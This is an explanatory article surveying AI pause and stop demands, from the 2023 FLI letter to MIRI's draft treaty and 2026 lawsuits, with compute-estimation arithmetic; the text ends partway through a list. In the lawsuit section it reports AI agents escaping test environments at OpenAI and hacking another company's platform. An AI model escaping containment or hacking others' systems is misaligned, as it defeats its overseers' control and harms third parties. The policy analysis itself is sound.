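# What AI stop demands would halt: training, deployment, inference or algorithmic research

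## Which activities make AI more capable?

A stop demand is any public call, treaty draft, bill or lawsuit that seeks to pause or prohibit some advanced AI activity. Campaigners, legislators and researchers have issued many since 2023. Some would end the largest training runs, while others would keep new models off the market or forbid work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Developers make AI more capable in several ways and at different points in a model's life, so a rule that halts one activity can allow the others to continue.

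An AI model is a computer program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes those numbers step by step as the model processes data, which for a language model is mostly text split into short pieces called tokens. Running the trained model to get an output is called inference. Training and inference both consist of enormous amounts of arithmetic, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Total FLOP measures how much computation (or "compute") a task used, while FLOP per second measures speed. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

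### One model from research to daily use

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It is old by current standards, but few large models are as fully documented. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes most of the work behind it. Developers still usually follow the same sequence of steps, although the steps often overlap.

Algorithmic research seeks more capability from the same computation by improving architectures, training methods, data and ways of running models. Researchers at companies and universities do this work, which depends more on skill and many modest experiments than on one giant computer. Meta kept a standard design and attributed its gains mainly to better data and larger scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek changed more of its design. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for text a million tokens long, redesigning the mechanism that relates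 each token to earlier text cut the computation per token to 27% of the previous model's. Analysts sometimes express such progress as effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If new methods do the work of three times the computation, a run of 10^24 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^24. A ban on algorithmic research would slow these gains, but developers could still apply more computation to known methods.

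Small experiments come next. Meta's team trained models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, on compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. They found the model size with the lowest prediction error at each budget, fitted a curve through these results, and extended it to the budget planned for the flagship. This predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion training tokens, and Meta chose 405 billion and 15.6 trillion. The team also used the small models and the older Llama 2 family to forecast the flagship's score on a reasoning benchmark. The forecast was only slightly low, although the flagship used 3,800 times as much computation as the largest experiment.

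Such experiments cost little individually but add up to a large expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. These estimates have wide error bars. They also measure spending, and because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. A ban on large runs alone would still leave all of Meta's small experiments legal, though it would remove one reason for doing them.

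Pre-training is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. For Llama 3.1 405B, this took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip ran at 38 to 43% of its top speed, or roughly 400 trillion FLOP per second, a rate at which the run would take about 67 days without interruption. Pre-training on this scale requires trillions of tokens of cleaned text, a very large cluster, whether owned or rented, and engineers to keep it running. It produces a base model, which continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant. A ban on pre-training would stop new base models, but developers could keep the ones they have and continue building on them.

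Post-training is any training done after a model has been pre-trained. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. Meta put a model through several rounds of fine-tuning and adjustment to human preferences, which taught it to use tools and improved its coding and reasoning. These rounds also included the model's safety training, so a ban on all post-training would end that work too.

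Post-training has since become more elaborate. For DeepSeek-V4, the company trained separate specialist models in areas like mathematics and coding, then combined their skills through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Post-training has traditionally needed far fewer chips than pre-training, and outside firms can do it with models pre-trained by others. Developers also use it to produce reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long chain of intermediate text before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) found that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A demand that covers only pre-training would allow both to continue.

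Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without public release. It requires chips to run the model, staff who know how to use it and often software that connects it to tools. Meta used its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, to improve the smaller ones, and it had already used Llama 2 to judge which web pages were good enough to train on. People still directed this work, whereas in recursive self-improvement AI systems would design and build more capable AI systems, which would then do the same. A ban on public release would not stop internal deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know little about how developers use models internally.

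Release takes little computation. Meta published the parameters of both the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Meta held back its experimental versions for images, video and speech, which were still under development. Other companies keep the parameters private and offer access through a website or a programming interface. A company can switch off access to a model that runs only on its own machines, but a later ban on release would not remove the copies of Llama that people had already downloaded.

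Daily use involves everyone who runs a model or pays someone else to run it. It takes a great deal of computation, called inference compute to distinguish it from the compute used in training. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and development and serving about one billion users. Developers also study how people use their products and fine-tune the models in response. A ban on use would switch off products that people already rely on. A cap on heavy inference would be narrower, restricting long-running tasks but not short exchanges.

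### How to estimate the computation

Two approximations cover most of the arithmetic in this subject, and both follow from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, a model multiplies an input by each of its parameters and adds up the results. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N for a model with N parameters, and inference requires little else. Training needs a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, which brings the total to 6N per token. Hence:

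Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster like Meta's, with 16,384 chips, would finish in about 16 days. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the chip time would cost between $9 million and $19 million.

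Running the same model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and 45 billion such answers would match the training run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. At that volume, the example model would use 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP a year, four fifths of what its training took.

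Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called the active ones, to process each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, counts only active parameters for training as well. Counting them all would overstate the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro by a factor of about 33.

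| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | FLOP per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^10 |

The training figures in the table cover only pre-training. The formulas also leave out the compute needed to relate each token to the text before it. By Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, this adds about 4% to the compute needed to run Llama 3.1 405B with 8,000 tokens of text in context, and about two thirds at its maximum of 128,000. For a reasoning model that writes at great length, 2N per token can therefore be well below the actual compute.

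When a developer keeps the parameter count secret, researchers can still estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI puts that share at 30 to 50% for large runs. The method doesn't require knowing the model's design, which makes it useful for checking a developer's figures from outside.

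### Why the training run became the usual target

Early pause proposals focused on the size of the training run because large runs were expensive, and their size could be measured in advance and was thought to track capability. The belief that size tracked capability came from research on scaling. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computation for training, by about 11% for each tenfold increase when they allocate it optimally, and that the pattern held across eight orders of magnitude. Prediction error does not directly measure skill at a task, and the relation assumes fixed methods and data. But larger runs did generally produce more capable models, and companies, including Meta, planned around the pattern.

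The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, would prefer to limit capabilities directly. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that it does not do so because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. They can, however, calculate the FLOP of a planned run before it starts. It also helps that the largest runs need so many chips that few organisations can afford them. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can verify how much computation a customer used without learning the details of the model.

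Governments were setting similar training-compute thresholds at the time, meaning numbers of training FLOP above which a rule applies. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 set one at 10^26 operations for reporting to the government, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Neither prohibits anything solely because it exceeds the threshold. Heim and Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, but argued that computation is too crude a measure to determine which safeguards a model needs. A stop demand that forbids every run above a threshold relies on the number considerably more than they recommended.

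A fixed training-compute threshold also covers more models each year. In Epoch AI's data on notable models, the first with an estimated training run above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and the trend pointed to around 30 by the start of 2027. Training compute has also become a weaker guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less of it than the earlier GPT-4.5. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) notes in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that, on some benchmarks, a model without reasoning would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave post-training out of the count, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

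A demand's trigger can be a quantity of computation, a capability or an activity. A quantity trigger applies once a task passes a set amount of computation. For example, MIRI proposes to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that the 100-billion-parameter example exceeds ninefold. A capability trigger applies to systems that can do certain things, such as outperform people at most cognitive tasks, regardless of how much computation went into them. An activity trigger applies to specific conduct, such as publishing a model's parameters or using AI systems to design their successors, regardless of the model's size.

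## What do the open letters and campaigns ask to stop?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first widely signed stop demand in March 2023, days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. More than 31,000 people have signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The demand applied to AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a capability threshold that FLI later suggested measuring by the amount of computation.

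### Limits on training runs, 2023 to 2024

The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. They also quoted OpenAI's remark that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast the compute for new models grows, and said that point had arrived.

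FLI's 2023 open letter asked labs to stop only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It did not call for "a pause on AI development in general", and it urged researchers to make existing systems more accurate, safe and transparent. Nine days later, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the pause would not affect the use of systems already on the market. OpenAI could therefore have kept selling access to GPT-4 without limiting its use. Small experiments and algorithmic research could also have continued, and competitors could have trained and released models up to GPT-4's level.

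It is less clear whether the letter's pause covers post-training, because the letter does not define "more powerful". OpenAI would have had to train GPT-4 further to make it more accurate, and a more accurate GPT-4 is arguably more powerful than the original. In the FAQs, FLI instead wrote of models "larger than GPT-4", called total training computation a good proxy for power, and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. FLI did not name a number, and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so other laboratories could not have known exactly what the threshold was. A company that outperformed GPT-4 with half the computation would have broken the pause as worded in the letter but stayed within a threshold set at GPT-4's training compute.

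Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought six months far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which Time magazine published the same month, he demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He considered exempting AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, and not on text from the internet, but said he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

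Yudkowsky also wanted a ceiling on the computation anyone may use to train an AI system, and he wanted governments to lower it over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. To hold effective compute constant, the ceiling would have to fall by the same factor as efficiency rises. Yudkowsky gave neither a starting number nor a rate, but if the ceiling started at 10^25 FLOP and efficiency tripled every year, governments would have to cut it to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. The ceiling would not prohibit algorithmic research, but it would cancel much of the benefit if someone could measure the efficiency gains and governments responded in time.

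Yudkowsky went beyond training when he called on governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He described these clusters as the places where developers refine the most powerful AIs, but companies use the same kind of hardware to serve their customers. Taken literally, the demand would also end much of the daily use of large models. Read more narrowly, it would close only the clusters that developers use for training. Yudkowsky did not discuss the release of existing models or what people could do with copies on smaller machines. To enforce the shutdown, he wanted governments to track every GPU sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

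PauseAI, an international campaign group, later put numbers on the GPT-4 line. Under the proposal from PauseAI (2024), a model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any one of these tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters
- its training took more than 10^25 FLOP
- its expected capabilities exceed GPT-4's.

PauseAI would ban training such a general model until its safety can be guaranteed, and it accepts that this may never happen. This version is dated 9 October 2024 and was still on the group's website in May 2026.

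The tests cover different models. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeds the computation limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the limit, but the model has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and is in any case more capable than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, so the computation limit is stricter than the GPT-4 comparison suggests. Smaller models now routinely outperform GPT-4, so the capability test alone would rule out training most new general models, whatever their size.

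PauseAI does not distinguish pre-training from post-training. If the limit of 10^25 FLOP covers all the computation a developer has ever used on a model, any further training of a model already over the limit produces another prohibited model. If regulators count each training run separately, most fine-tuning would fall well below the computation limit.

The proposal also covers much smaller runs. PauseAI wants a treaty to set up an international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would have to approve new training runs above a certain size. The group gives 1 billion parameters as an example. Training a model of that size on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP. At the chip speed Meta achieved and the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, the chip time would cost roughly $6,000 to $13,000. Many university laboratories could afford this, so the approval rule would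 cover many experiments that the pause itself would not.

The same agency would approve deployments only after testers had found no dangerous capabilities. This goes well beyond the 2023 letter, which did not ask for limits on deployment. PauseAI does not specify whether companies would need approval for models they already sell, or for using a new model internally. It exempts narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. An undated companion page, *Pausing AI development might go wrong*, explains that the group chose a size threshold because developers would have strong incentives to stretch any definition of "narrow".

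On that page PauseAI also concedes that the 10^25 threshold may not be safe, since changes in data, training algorithms or the way people run a model can improve performance greatly. In response, the 2024 proposal includes two longer-term measures for governments to consider. The first is limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and of "runtime improvements", or better ways of running a finished model. The second is limiting advances in chips. PauseAI expects that otherwise someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars. Publication limits would still let companies do the research and keep the results private. PauseAI separately supports a ban on training with copyrighted material, which would restrict most current language-model training at any scale, but the group lists it only among measures that slow development.

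Stop AI, a smaller protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, has campaigned for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. PauseAI, by contrast, would let training resume once developers know how to do it safely and under democratic control. A ban on AGI needs a definition of AGI before anyone can tell which projects it covers.

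### A ban on an outcome, 2025

FLI's next major stop demand was the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They would lift it only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build such AI safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports doing so. The statement mentions neither GPT-4 nor training. A short preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. FLI's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, distinguishes superintelligence from AI tools, which FLI hopes will help people flourish.

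The intent of the exemption for tools is clear, but the prohibition specifies an outcome rather than an activity. A developer cannot know before a training run whether it will produce a superintelligence, so somebody would have to decide which steps are too risky. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a supportive commentary, interprets the prohibition as barring any action that has a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence.

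How much that rule would stop depends on how soon superintelligence is expected. Many of the statement's critics did not expect it within a few years. If they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in that time, according to the commentary. But someone who expects superintelligence from the next generation of models would have to stop most work on them, including post-training, and the ban would then cover most of what the leading companies do.

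The statement might even cover inference. One commenter who had signed it wanted it to prohibit AGI too, arguing that nobody can identify work that leads to AGI but definitely not to superintelligence. The commenter wrote that a developer with a true AGI could get to superintelligence just by adding hardware to make it think faster, or by running many copies in parallel. If so, the last step would involve no training, and a ban on developing superintelligence would have to restrict how people run an existing model.

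Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, objected to the whole approach. He thought people would not enjoy signing any workable version of the ban, because enforcing it would require a powerful global body. He was most troubled by the condition that developers first show superintelligence to be safe, and said he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. Researchers would presumably need to build and study increasingly capable systems to reach a consensus on safety, and the ban might forbid those systems.

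Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The writer Scott Alexander similarly argued that a statement of intent shows people that others share their concern, and that they can then work out specific plans. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. The analogy supports making the demand before settling the details, but it is less helpful for deciding what the demand covers. Inspectors can see a child at work, whereas two experts can look at the same training run and disagree about whether it is a step towards superintelligence.

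### Automated research and more capable systems, 2026

By 2026 attention had moved to AI systems that do AI research. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduced the full text a day later, when the letter had 1,224 signatories. The employees wrote that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

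The employees asked for the means to slow development later. Nobody would have to halt anything now, so this is not strictly a stop demand. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The phrase "automated AI development" suggests internal deployment for research, but the employees also wrote of pacing "frontier-wide progress", which could include large training runs and new releases. They did not say which of these they wanted to be able to slow. A government that wanted to pace automated research could limit the number of AI agents working on it, the chips available to them or the training runs that use their results, and each limit would require different tools.

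The text is broad enough for people with different views on stopping AI development to sign, as long as they want the option to exist. One signatory, an OpenAI employee, wrote that they were "not in favor of stopping" and would fight to make sure any pause ended. Another signatory from OpenAI, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development".

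Four nonprofit organisations asked for something much more immediate on 12 November. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want two court orders:

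- The companies may not develop or deploy AI systems more capable than their most capable systems on the day of the complaint.
- They may not use AI systems to conduct or direct, autonomously, research aimed at more capable ones.

The first order would stop a company from using pre-training, fine-tuning or distillation to exceed the capabilities of its best system, however little computation this took. Companies could keep running their present products and develop cheaper models that were no more capable. They could also make existing systems safer, as long as this did not make them more capable. In these respects the order resembles the 2023 letter, but it also covers post-training and sets the limit at the systems of November 2026 instead of GPT-4.

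Much would depend on how the court interpreted "system". If it means a model together with its tools and the computation it uses to answer, a company might break the order by letting an old model work for longer or by combining many copies of it. If it means only the model, those gains would stay legal. If the baseline includes unreleased models, a company could still release the strongest one it has built. The court would also have to decide whether the baseline is each company's own best system or the best that any of the five has, which would matter a great deal to any company that is behind.

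The second order has an activity trigger and is the clearest attempt in any of these demands to prohibit recursive self-improvement. It would restrict a form of internal deployment that none of the 2023 demands mentioned. The order concerns research that AI systems carry out or direct autonomously, so human researchers could apparently keep looking for better algorithms, even with AI assistance. It is unclear how much human supervision a company would need to comply. Neither order would bind companies outside the lawsuit.

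The plaintiffs' legal argument covers more than these two requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they describe five practices as unlawful. Two are recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. The other three are the deployment of systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs allege that some current systems have already behaved in these ways, but the two orders would leave those systems in use.

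State governments have made narrower requests. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). In October eight other states sought an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. Both requests set conditions on development that OpenAI could in principle meet. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards in place. This voluntary pause applied to training and left existing products on sale, as did the one FLI had asked for.

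### Support for short demands

Campaigners have a practical reason to leave out details. The 2023 letter, which ran to several paragraphs and listed new regulations, has 31,810 signatures on FLI's website, while the one-sentence statement of 2025 has 134,015. Rising public concern may explain the growth as much as brevity does. But the range of signatories is also unusual. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, who would probably not have agreed on a threshold in FLOP or on which agency should enforce it.

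The same trade-off shaped the employees' letter. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, went through it clause by clause and wanted it to mention an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Zvi Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but thought that the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. He called one of the phrases Soares criticised, "address emerging risks", "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and defended it on the grounds that governments first need to know that people inside the companies are worried and can work out the interventions afterwards. The letter did attract people who had rejected earlier demands. Ball, who had criticised the Statement on Superintelligence nine months earlier, signed it. He explained that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent.

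Signatures are weak evidence of which activity people want to stop. FLI acknowledged in its FAQs that not all signatories of the 2023 letter fully agreed with it, and most had first seen the text when FLI asked them to sign. Bengio, whom FLI had consulted on the draft, wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he signed to alert the public to the need to slow the acceleration of AI development. That reason does not commit him to the letter's GPT-4 threshold.

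Opponents can exploit the ambiguity too. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, described the 2025 statement as a "Stop AI" letter, although its signatories had asked only for a ban on superintelligence. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* complains that critics have for years used the 2023 letter to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as though they all wanted an immediate pause. A more exact text would be harder to misread, but it would also give potential supporters more to disagree with. A legislator who cites 134,015 signatures in support of a bill still has to decide whether to prohibit training runs, releases or automated research, and cannot assume that the signatories would make the same choice.

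## What do the detailed treaty plans forbid?

A month after FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, MIRI researchers published a draft agreement that shows what such a prohibition could look like in law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft's fifteen articles include rules on training, computer chips, research and the running of models. The researchers offer the text as an example for negotiators and describe its numbers as guesses.

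Article I forbids member states from developing or deploying superintelligence, defined as AI so far beyond human ability that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody could apply that definition to a training run in advance, the coalition would presume that any unauthorised development above the training limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. An inspector would only have to show that a run exceeded those limits, not that it would have produced superintelligence.

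### Limits on training

The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sets three thresholds, and the post-training threshold is ten times stricter than the general training threshold.

| FLOP in one run | Pre-training a new model | Post-training any model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | No approval needed |
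| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A developer who used the full 10^24 FLOP could train a model with 30 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens. MIRI estimates that a run that size would cost around a million dollars. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much computation.

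The draft sets a separate limit on post-training because of models like Llama. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using the published models, but think governments can prevent large modifications. The draft therefore classes any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Otherwise a developer could take an old model, call further training a new pre-training run and use ten times as much computation.

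The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP is enough to train Llama 3.1 405B on about 41 billion more tokens, or 0.26% of what Meta used for pre-training. It is enough to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has far fewer active parameters, on about 340 billion. By Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb that fine-tuning takes 1% of pre-training compute, fine-tuning Llama would take 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly four times the limit. So the draft would let a company adapt its largest existing models for particular customers, but not repeat the kind of post-training that turned the base model into a finished product, if that took the usual 1%.

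The limit applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Ten runs of slightly less than 10^22 FLOP each would together come close to the post-training limit without needing approval. Inspectors at a large data centre would probably notice the pattern, but negotiators would have to write a rule against it.

Governments would have to report each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, before it starts. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing, and either may refuse or ask for changes. The code may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains. During training, the technical body can request copies of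 the unfinished model and order a pause if its capabilities or behaviour look worrying.

These rules are stricter than those in an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That version had the same thresholds but let a developer go ahead if the new international agency did not respond within 30 days. Under the November draft, one unwilling inspector could block any run above 10^22 FLOP anywhere in the coalition. At the prices MIRI uses, a run of that size costs around $10,000, so many university projects would need the consent of two foreign governments, or of one foreign government and their own.

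The technical body may exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Some exempt activities could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The director-general, who runs the technical body, must judge the activity safe, and either the United States or China can veto the exemption.

### Why 10^24?

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They did not think models of this size were dangerous with the methods of the time, so a limit just below them seemed safe. They also wanted a margin for better methods. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. At the commonly cited rate of threefold progress a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what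 had taken 3 to 9 × 10^24.

They considered a higher limit, which would be easier to police because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more conspicuous than one of 10^24 on 1,000, but they gave this little weight. They aim to prevent superintelligence, not to freeze AI at its present level, so they could in principle allow models somewhat better than today's. But they do not know how much better, so they recommend staying below the current frontier as a precaution.

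MIRI admits that little supports its limit of 10^24 FLOP, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws cannot settle the question, because they predict a model's error and not its practical abilities. MIRI calls the choice a "gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is not enough with the methods available when the agreement begins. It also gambles that any secret research after that date will not make 10^22 FLOP, the lower threshold, enough. MIRI argues for a low limit by comparing the situation to driving in fog, where a driver who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake. That argument supports caution, but it would support 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP about as well as 10^24.

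The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP has a more practical basis. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to reach it, so hobbyists would not do so by accident, and models trained at that scale had so far appeared harmless.

### Who could lower the limits?

Any fixed limit weakens as methods improve, so the draft makes its numerical limits easier to change than the rest of the text. The technical body would test models trained within the limits to see what a given amount of computation can now achieve, and the director-general would propose changes based on the results. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general could immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted size of chip clusters or the boundaries of forbidden research. These emergency changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved them.

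That council initially has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Requiring consensus protects against pressure to relax the rules, as Scher and colleagues argue, but it also makes the rules harder to tighten. If efficiency rises and the two governments disagree about the response, the old, higher limit returns after 30 days. The earlier treaty draft gave the decision to a council of 15 countries voting by majority, which could have lowered a limit over the objection of the United States or China. Scher and colleagues switched to consensus because they think no agreement would be viable without both countries, and each would presumably insist on a veto. Other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not vote on the thresholds.

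### Chips and existing models

The draft also regulates hardware, because people could otherwise evade the training limits in secret. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government has declared to the coalition. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them under monitoring. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they are. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards and halt production at plants it cannot monitor. It could also cap the number made each year. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

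The cluster limit is meant to make a prohibited run impractically slow on unmonitored chips. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the general training limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only about 73 days to reach the post-training limit of 10^23. The chip rules therefore protect the general limit much better than the post-training one. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters this small.

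People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give running current versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use. The draft also contains no general ban on releasing models, so a company could apparently publish the parameters of one it already has. But if the technical body cannot confirm that the chips at a site are not doing prohibited work, the operator must switch them off. The technical body may also limit how fast chips run or exchange data, to tell permitted use from forbidden training. A legal service that relies on fast connections between many chips could then become slower or more expensive.

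The authors permit inference because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. Barnett, one of the four authors, makes the same judgement a year later in *The Closing Window* (2026), but says governments would have to monitor inference too if someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, or do enough AI research to produce one that could. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few, so governments would have to find and supervise much smaller clusters. Barnett thinks this might prove prohibitively difficult and that it would cost far less never to train such a model.

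This permission is the part of the agreement that recent progress is most likely to undermine. Goemans (2026) argues that rules aimed at models become less effective as more of the gains come from elsewhere, such as extra computation when a model is used, the software built around it, or access to restricted data and equipment. None of these requires a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues reply that they chose a permissive agreement to preserve the benefits of existing AI. They say it would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but acknowledge that this could change with delay. According to the employees' letter, companies believed by July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research. By MIRI's own reasoning, that is one of the capabilities that would make free use of existing models unsafe.

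### Forbidden research

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

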